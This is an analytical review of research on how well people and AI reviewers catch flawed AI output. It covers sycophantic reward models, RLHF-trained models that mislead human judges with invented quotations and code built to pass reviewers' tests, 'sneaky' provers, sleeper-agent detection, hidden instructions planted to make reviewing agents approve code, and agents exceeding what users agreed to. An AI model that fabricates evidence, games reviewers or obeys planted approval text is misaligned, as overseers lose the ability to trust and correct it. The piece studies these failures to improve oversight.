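Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score wrong answers above right ones. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated more responses and kept the highest-scoring one, it agreed with the user's mistake more often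 on those questions and less often on the rest. So the same training can reduce errors on most questions while entrenching them on a large minority. The researchers didn't ask people to judge the responses, however.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Shapira and colleagues cite an account from OpenAI that attributes such a change to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. The episode shows that preference training can reward the wrong thing, but because people noticed the flattery, it doesn't show that such training makes errors harder to see.

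### Judging a model's answers before and after training

Direct evidence requires people to judge answers from the same model before and after preference training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They used two small models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about seven billion parameters and far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

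Llama 2 answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, it chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

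The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One imitated people's judgements of arguments from an earlier debate experiment. The other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

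The researchers then sampled 250 questions from each benchmark and had people judge the answers from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Reviewers didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more money for correct decisions. The researchers had already dismissed people who did badly in practice rounds or blindly agreed with the model, so the remaining reviewers were probably better than most.

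| Task and reward | Reviewers' accuracy, before → after | Miss rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call the miss rate the "false positive rate". The increases they highlight, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, the miss rates rose by between 50% and 62%.

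The models' accuracy hardly changed, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The miss rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain why they rose.

The first row suggests that reviewers got worse at recognising errors, rather than just more willing to approve. After the model was trained, they made the right decision 41.5% of the time, although roughly half of the answers were correct. They would have done better by approving everything or tossing a coin. They didn't put in less effort, either. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the setting,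 made more mistakes after training. The programming result is the least certain of the three, with only ten reviewers and a p-value of 0.049.

#### How the wrong answers changed

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. On a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of statistics, including a benefit to the British economy of $1.7 billion a year, and the reviewer cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also quoted real passages selectively. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which reviewers noticed easily. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical mistakes were subtler.

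In programming, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but the trained model's could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed all of the reviewer's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's, while the untrained model's program failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58% of the benchmark's. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so reviewers relied more on tests.

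The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first. In one problem, a clerk who starts with no money sells 25-ruble tickets to people with 25-, 50- or 100-ruble notes, and the program must decide whether the clerk can always give change. The untrained model's program looked up the two previous customers even at the front of the queue, where there are none, and the reviewer spotted this. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it checked for that case and passed all five tests the reviewer wrote.

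Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for matching the benchmarks' correct answers. Accuracy then improved, and the miss rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. In the reading task, the arguments for wrong answers were generally unconvincing, and reviewers often said they were unsure. This suggests that flaws in the rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the increase in misses.

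The researchers also tested an automated detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at recognising flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write bad code when its prompt contained a trigger. But it did little better than guessing on the incorrect programs in this experiment. As with error seeding in the 1970s, success at detecting planted flaws was a poor predictor of success at detecting natural ones.

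### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reading experiment was much less like ordinary training than it had seemed. The reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

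The model itself received only the beginning of each story, because the code cut the text to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. When they reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In the Chatbot Arena version, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, which is what guessing would produce. A model that can't answer correctly more often can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

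They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full story available to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to about 72%, whereas it had originally slipped while the reward rose.

This is strong evidence that the original setup kept the model from becoming more accurate. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so their result doesn't show whether the remaining errors became harder to catch. In the selection example, accuracy rises by 20 points and the miss rate also rises. A model that is right 72% of the time could still produce more convincing arguments than before in the other 28% of cases.

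In the corrected run, the team restored the full story, but they also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. When they kept those changes and removed the full story again, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern "entirely" to the missing text, but their own test contradicts this. The text clearly matters for accuracy, but something about the older model or the prompts also contributed to the pattern.

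Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say they chose the flawed rewards deliberately, to imitate human judges who don't have time to check a long article. They neither told the models to deceive anyone nor rewarded deception directly, and they say that cutting long texts is common in training outside the largest companies. They still call the deception unintended, but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

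The reply is fair about intention but less convincing about realism. A reward model can't check anything without the story, whereas a judge who has the story and three minutes can check some things, as the study's own reviewers could. Judges in the earlier debate experiment also lacked the full story, but they had a tool that verified quotations. The paper had also described its methods as standard practice. A table in its appendix omits the story from the inputs of both the reward model and the answering model, so readers could hardly have worked out from it that the reward model lacked the story.

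The reading experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. If training rewards arguments without a check on their truth, and the model can't find the truth either, its wrong answers can become much more convincing to people. The size of the effect is unknown when raters can check some of the facts. The narrower claim is still relevant to plans, because people who rate a plan before anyone carries it out can't see how it would turn out.

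The programming result holds up better. Its reward came from a real but incomplete check, much like the ones people made. However, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the programming experiment. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, though they question how strongly ordinary training with paid raters creates it, since the known cases in real products involved feedback from users.

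### Training for solutions that people can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also make its errors harder to catch. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers. 75 people judged whether the model's solutions from several stages of training were correct. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and had 45 seconds for each, without a calculator or scratch paper.

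The model solved more problems as training went on, but the judges became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most. The solutions grew longer, often working through a problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The training had not rewarded the model for persuading anyone. Because the judges had only 45 seconds, length alone may account for much of the decline.

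This seems to conflict with Wen's result that rewarding correctness raised the miss rate only a little, but the studies differed. A program has to work to pass every test, whereas Kirchner's model could write almost anything before its final answer. The time limits were also different, and Kirchner and colleagues reported overall accuracy, which combines misses with false alarms.

To keep the model's solutions readable, or "legible", Kirchner and colleagues trained it (the "prover") together with a much smaller model (the "verifier"). Each round of training had two steps.

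1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples with known answers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

In the next round, the verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so the earlier tricks become less effective. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, the helpful solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. However, the model solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

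The human judges had played no part in the training, so writing solutions for a small model to check had also made them easier for people to check. But this worked only when the verifier was neither too small nor too large. With a verifier one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, measured by training compute, training became unstable and the solutions turned into nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

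Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version closer to ordinary preference training, in which the prover's reward depended only on convincing the verifier. In a pilot with ten judges, people's accuracy on this version did not change significantly from one round to the next, but they got worse at judging the sneaky solutions over successive rounds. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected both results, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. It is therefore weak evidence both that rewarding approval alone is harmless and that sneaky solutions become harder for people to catch.

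The method also requires problems with known answers, which plans usually lack, so developers would have to train models on mathematics and hope they also learn to write checkable plans. Kirchner's team studied only one set of fairly easy problems and did not test whether the training carries over.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes a way to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy. One model is trained only to solve problems, and a second, the "translator", is trained to rewrite each solution so that a weaker system can check it, while keeping the original answer. But the translation also has to preserve the mistakes. If the translator keeps a wrong answer but replaces a faulty step with a plausible one, the reviewer is less likely to catch the error than in the original solution.

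## Critiques, debate and other help for the reviewer, 2021 to 2026

Developers can also leave an AI's output as it is and give the reviewer an assistant, usually another AI. The assistant may explain the output, criticise it or debate another assistant in front of the reviewer. It is hard to test whether this helps in the cases that matter most, where nobody can tell whether the output is flawed and so the reviewer's judgment can't be scored.

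### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts supervise the model with whatever help the researchers want to test, but without help from the experts, who judge the results afterwards. For example, people with no medical training could try to get reliable medical advice out of a model, and doctors would then check it. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model that outperformed all experts, except that the experts can still find their mistakes.

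Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first, simplified experiment on scalable oversight, meaning supervision that should keep working when a model becomes more capable than its supervisors. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to look through. They could chat with a model that often made mistakes.

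| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% correct | 49% correct |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants cross-examined the model. Some restarted the conversation for each option and asked whether it was true or false, to expose inconsistent answers. For the stories, they asked the model for quotations and looked them up.

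The human results come from only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth from each task who scored too high alone (84% and 89%) to count as a non-expert. The study used existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which reviewers of real work seldom do. Even so, when the four participants' combined answer had the highest confidence level, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

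*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) adapts sandwiching to software. The non-expert describes a program in ordinary language but cannot check the code, and the expert only evaluates the result.

### Explanations

An explanation could help reviewers by exposing bad reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw a recommended answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument about the logic question. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was about as accurate as people.

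On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any task, even when a researcher had written them. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

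The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and participants learned after each item whether they had been right, so they may have noticed that the AI was making obvious errors.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a larger effect with ChatGPT. They asked 80 people to judge claims, half of them false, that other people had written to be hard to verify. ChatGPT had judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table shows how often participants were right, along with d′. The d′ values are calculated from these averages and count any answer that differed from ChatGPT's as a rejection, although only the two groups that saw ChatGPT's explanation knew its verdict.

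| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.3 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.8 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 1.0 |

Overall, people with the explanation did about as well as people with the passages (74% and 73%) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people with no help.

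When people saw arguments for both sides, their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT was wrong but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right, and d′ hardly changed. The second argument seems to have made people less willing to agree with ChatGPT, but not much better at judging when they should. Each group had only 16 people, so small differences in d′ mean little.

When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. That clue will become rarer as models improve. When Wen and colleagues trained their reading-comprehension model on human approval, its arguments for wrong answers became more consistent.

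Clear explanations also affect which code people choose. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. Apart from correctness, participants favoured fixes that made clear how they removed the vulnerability, kept the program working and looked easy to install. When the researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two fixes, some switched to it. Both fixes passed the relevant tests, and the study measured preferences, so it can't show whether a clear explanation led anyone to accept a flawed fix.

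### Critiques

A critique points out flaws in the AI's answer, whereas an explanation usually supports it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. One critique pointed out that a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the setting was a video game.

The researchers asked reviewers to list the flaws in summaries of long passages, and half of the time also showed them eight critiques written by the model. In some summaries, a person had planted a flaw designed to be hard to notice. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. They reported at least one flaw in 54% of the model's own summaries without critiques and 78% with them.

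Reviewers who see eight complaints may report more flaws just because they have more complaints to agree with. To check this, the researchers asked the people who had planted the flaws to judge whether the reported flaws were real. About 71% were real with critiques and 73% without, while the average number of real flaws reported per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. The share of real flaws should have fallen more if reviewers had only become readier to complain, which suggests that the critiques helped them see flaws. Even with critiques, they missed 55% of the planted flaws. All the summaries were flawed, so the researchers could not measure how often reviewers would raise false alarms about sound ones.

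#### Planted and natural bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critiques of code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write them.

1. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. They compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them, knowing which bug a good critique should mention.
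3. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

Other contractors reviewed the code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per example and could run the code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software and to the difficulty of the bugs.

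One of their examples is the folder task from Perry's experiment, in which a function may open files only from "/safedir". Unlike the four-line version, ChatGPT's code resolved the two dots in an address, but it then checked only whether the result began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that a symbolic link or a similarly named folder could defeat this check. For instance, "/safedir-old/salaries.txt" also begins with "/safedir".

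The test had biases in both directions. The researchers had asked contractors to plant bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder for critics. But CriticGPT had trained on bugs of the same kind, and the contractors hadn't. An earlier reviewer had already found each of the natural bugs, so the test can't show whether a critic catches natural bugs that people miss.

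The published results for natural bugs are also inconsistent. The abstract reports that people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT over ordinary ChatGPT, which is a much less impressive comparison.

#### Invented bugs

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did, so the researchers also gave contractors its critiques to edit. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own, so they mainly reduced false alarms while CriticGPT did most of the detection. The edited critiques covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT's did, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than people produced alone.

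People don't filter out every false alarm. OpenAI reported that its raters sometimes made mistakes after reading about an invented bug. This makes another result harder to interpret. CriticGPT reviewed answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT probably did find flaws that the first raters had missed, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. A persuasive critique may also have convinced some people that a sound answer was flawed.

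A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug and more likely to include an invented one, so developers have to choose a balance. A later post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a code reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code. It checks every proposed change inside the company. To keep the tool usable, its developers prioritized avoiding false alarms over catching every bug.

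### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that the judge could supervise systems that knew much more than the judge did.

The first human experiments gave little support to the idea. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues had people who knew a long passage write one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole passage were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. Short extracts from the passage did help. A follow-up that added a round of counterarguments also found no benefit. Si's arguments for both sides, which work much like a one-round debate, did no better than the Wikipedia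 passages.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters were again people who had access to the story, but judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the quotations they chose to reveal. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a single adviser. About half of the errors with a single adviser arose because the adviser withheld relevant evidence, which an opponent could have revealed.

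In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate which of two answers to a question was correct. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers. They were also more accurate after a debate than with a single adviser. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, presumably because this helped the debater with the correct answer more.

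The successful experiments differed from the failed ones in several ways at once, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. Parrish's judges read finished arguments, whereas in the later experiments debaters answered each other over several rounds and backed their arguments with quotations that judges could trust. Parrish's judges could also look at the passage for a limited time, which left less for the arguments to add.

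The comparisons used in the later experiments may also have made debate look better. Khan's 60% comes from judges who knew nothing about the story, so part of the rise to 88% reflects the information in the quotations. The single-adviser comparison controls for this, but few people would consult an adviser who was wrong half the time. One debater also always had the correct answer to defend, whereas both systems may miss a flaw in a real plan. Quotations also don't show whether a prediction about the plan's effects is right.

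### When people and AI work together

AI help can make people more accurate but still leave them less accurate than the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI's help 75% and the AI alone 87%. The other earlier studies they compared showed the same pattern.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. The combination tended to outperform people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse on decisions than on creating content, which is discouraging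 for review, because approving or rejecting an output is a decision.

The average covers many kinds of task and system, often much simpler than today's. It also doesn't show that human review is useless, because removing the people who review an AI's finished work means accepting everything it produces, including the flaws. The finding applies more directly when a second AI can do the reviewing, because a person who can overrule a better reviewer may do more harm than good.

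### Should agents replace human reviewers?

In June 2026, Monperrus argued that agents should take over most code review. Monperrus's reasons were that human reviewers offer little assurance for AI-written code, because they approve code that looks plausible and passes its tests, and that they can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. Monperrus proposed that an independent agent check each routine change, and that humans still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

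Much of the evidence on human detection supports the first part of the argument. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, for instance, participants failed to fix 61% of the silent defects, usually after a check that could not have exposed them. But people's weakness doesn't show that agents are good reviewers, and Monperrus presents no new experiment. Much of the case rests on how well agents fix reported problems, which someone has already noticed. Other evidence, on the quality of automated review comments, is more relevant but doesn't show what share of the flaws agents catch.

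Monperrus also concedes that models may overlook the mistakes they tend to make. If one model writes a function that checks only the beginning of an address, and a similar model considers that check adequate, their agreement is weak evidence that the function is safe. Monperrus proposes using several reviewing agents, potentially based on different models and instructions, and requiring all of them to approve. For security, he proposes specialised models.

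Suppose three agents each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, only 2.7% of flaws get past all three. But if 20% of flaws are invisible to every agent, about 20% still get through. Requiring all three to approve a change also adds false alarms. If each agent wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes, independently of the others, 27% of sound changes are blocked.

#### What AI and human reviewers notice

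*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much different models overlap. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers were correct, important and well supported. Most of the papers were from *Nature Communications*, and the rest were from *Nature* and its other sister journals. Some criticisms came from the papers' original human reviewers, and the rest from agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

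| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79% | 36% |

The last column favours the AI reviewers somewhat, because they could raise at most five points per paper, while human reviewers averaged about nine and so had more room for minor complaints. But the AI reviewers did useful work that people often skip. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had compared a paper's equations with its code, which the scientist seldom had time to do. Another AI reviewer, however, wrongly complained that a study of air pollution had ignored a known bias, although the paper contained an equation to correct it.

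The models' criticisms were much more alike than the human reviewers'. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, each from a different reviewer. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% from two human reviewers and about 5% from one human and one AI. The five-point limit may have increased the overlap between models, since each listed only its main concerns.

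This measures how often the models raise the same criticisms, but Monperrus's proposal depends on how often they miss the same ones, which another result measures more closely. On average, a single model raised 36% of the human criticisms that the scientists had judged correct, important and well supported. If the models' omissions were unrelated, three models together should have raised about 74%. They raised 59%, so the three companies' models seem to have overlooked many of the same points, and the other 41% of these criticisms would have been lost without the people.

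These results don't give a true detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the papers contained. Reviewing a scientific paper also differs from reviewing code. No human reviewer made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct, so the human reviewers missed things too. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement people, not replace them. A direct test of Monperrus's proposal would give several agents the same set of code changes, some flawed and some sound, with and without a human reviewer, and count the flaws that got through and the sound changes that were rejected.

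Unlike human reviewers, agents are also vulnerable to hidden instructions. Someone can write a comment or a name in the code that tells the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem. Using several models helps only if the same hidden text doesn't work on all of them.

Having people review the risky cases doesn't remove the dependence on agents either. Under the proposal, people would step in when agents report uncertainty or a change crosses a set risk threshold, so they would never see a flaw that every agent confidently overlooks in a routine-looking change.

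## Approving the actions and finished work of AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Someone who asks a chatbot a question gets one answer to check, but an agent working on a programming task may read dozens of files, run commands and rewrite code for an hour before it reports back. The user sees requests for permission along the way, a log of the agent's steps and the finished result. Because the user did little of the work, they may have to reconstruct what happened before they can judge the result.

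In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent, watched it run and reviewed its output. To save effort, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person supervising an agent is often also its user, trying to get their own work done at the same time.

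### Permission requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode in which it asks the user before most actions that change files, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, and a single line can delete a folder or upload a file.

Agents' requests for approval often give users little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most requests in current products show only the command, on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those 105, actions went ahead without review, in some cases because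 users had switched the requests off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports had both problems.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people screen an AI agent's requests for approval. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in coding sessions. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of a routine request, and the research firm running the study recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

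Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. When Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, auto mode blocked 89% of them. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
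|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have helped very little. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

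Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with research on people monitoring reliable machines. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the command's timing was randomized. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been answering more quickly from the start.

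#### How far the result carries

The testers weren't working on their own code, so deleting a folder in a test environment would not harm them, and some may have approved a command they would have refused in their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, since it made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers that month. It did not publish the commands or the share of harmless requests that testers refused.

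Without the share of harmless commands that testers refused, nobody can calculate how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is poor but better than chance. If they refused 14%, it would be about zero. Even so, only a very large bias could account for a gap between 14% and 89%, and subtlety is unlikely to explain the low detection rate because Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous.

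Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93% in March 2026. Neither figure measures how often users miss dangerous requests, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users look harder at some other things, such as plans, which they reject much more often.

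The 97% also excludes permission requests that users had turned off in advance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to real work than the experiment, but users chose which mode to work in, and a model graded the harm. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages will differ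 even if the modes are equally safe.

The automated check sometimes wrongly treats a user as having agreed to a dangerous action, a weakness that the experiment was unlikely to reveal. In March, Anthropic had tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, it detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems also missed some cases when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

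Users know what they meant, so they should do relatively well on these cases if they read the request. Participants in the experiment probably had little chance to use this advantage, because the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high, and in August it still advised users to check major changes to live systems themselves.

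#### Why people approve

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey suggesting that many developers review agents' code more closely than their actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of 201 respondents, 147 knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Their odds of often approving actions without close review were 2.8 times those of the other respondents, after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers in safety-critical work also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

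People who rely heavily on agents probably both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, in ways the adjustment didn't fully capture. This is more likely than that hearing about an incident makes people careless. The data are also self-reported, and the most careful developers may be the most willing to admit a lapse.

People who often approve an agent's actions do not necessarily trust it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that they may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving. Refusing can also create more work, because the agent then looks for another way to proceed, and the user may soon have to recognise the same danger in a differently worded command.

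### A silent defect from request to approval

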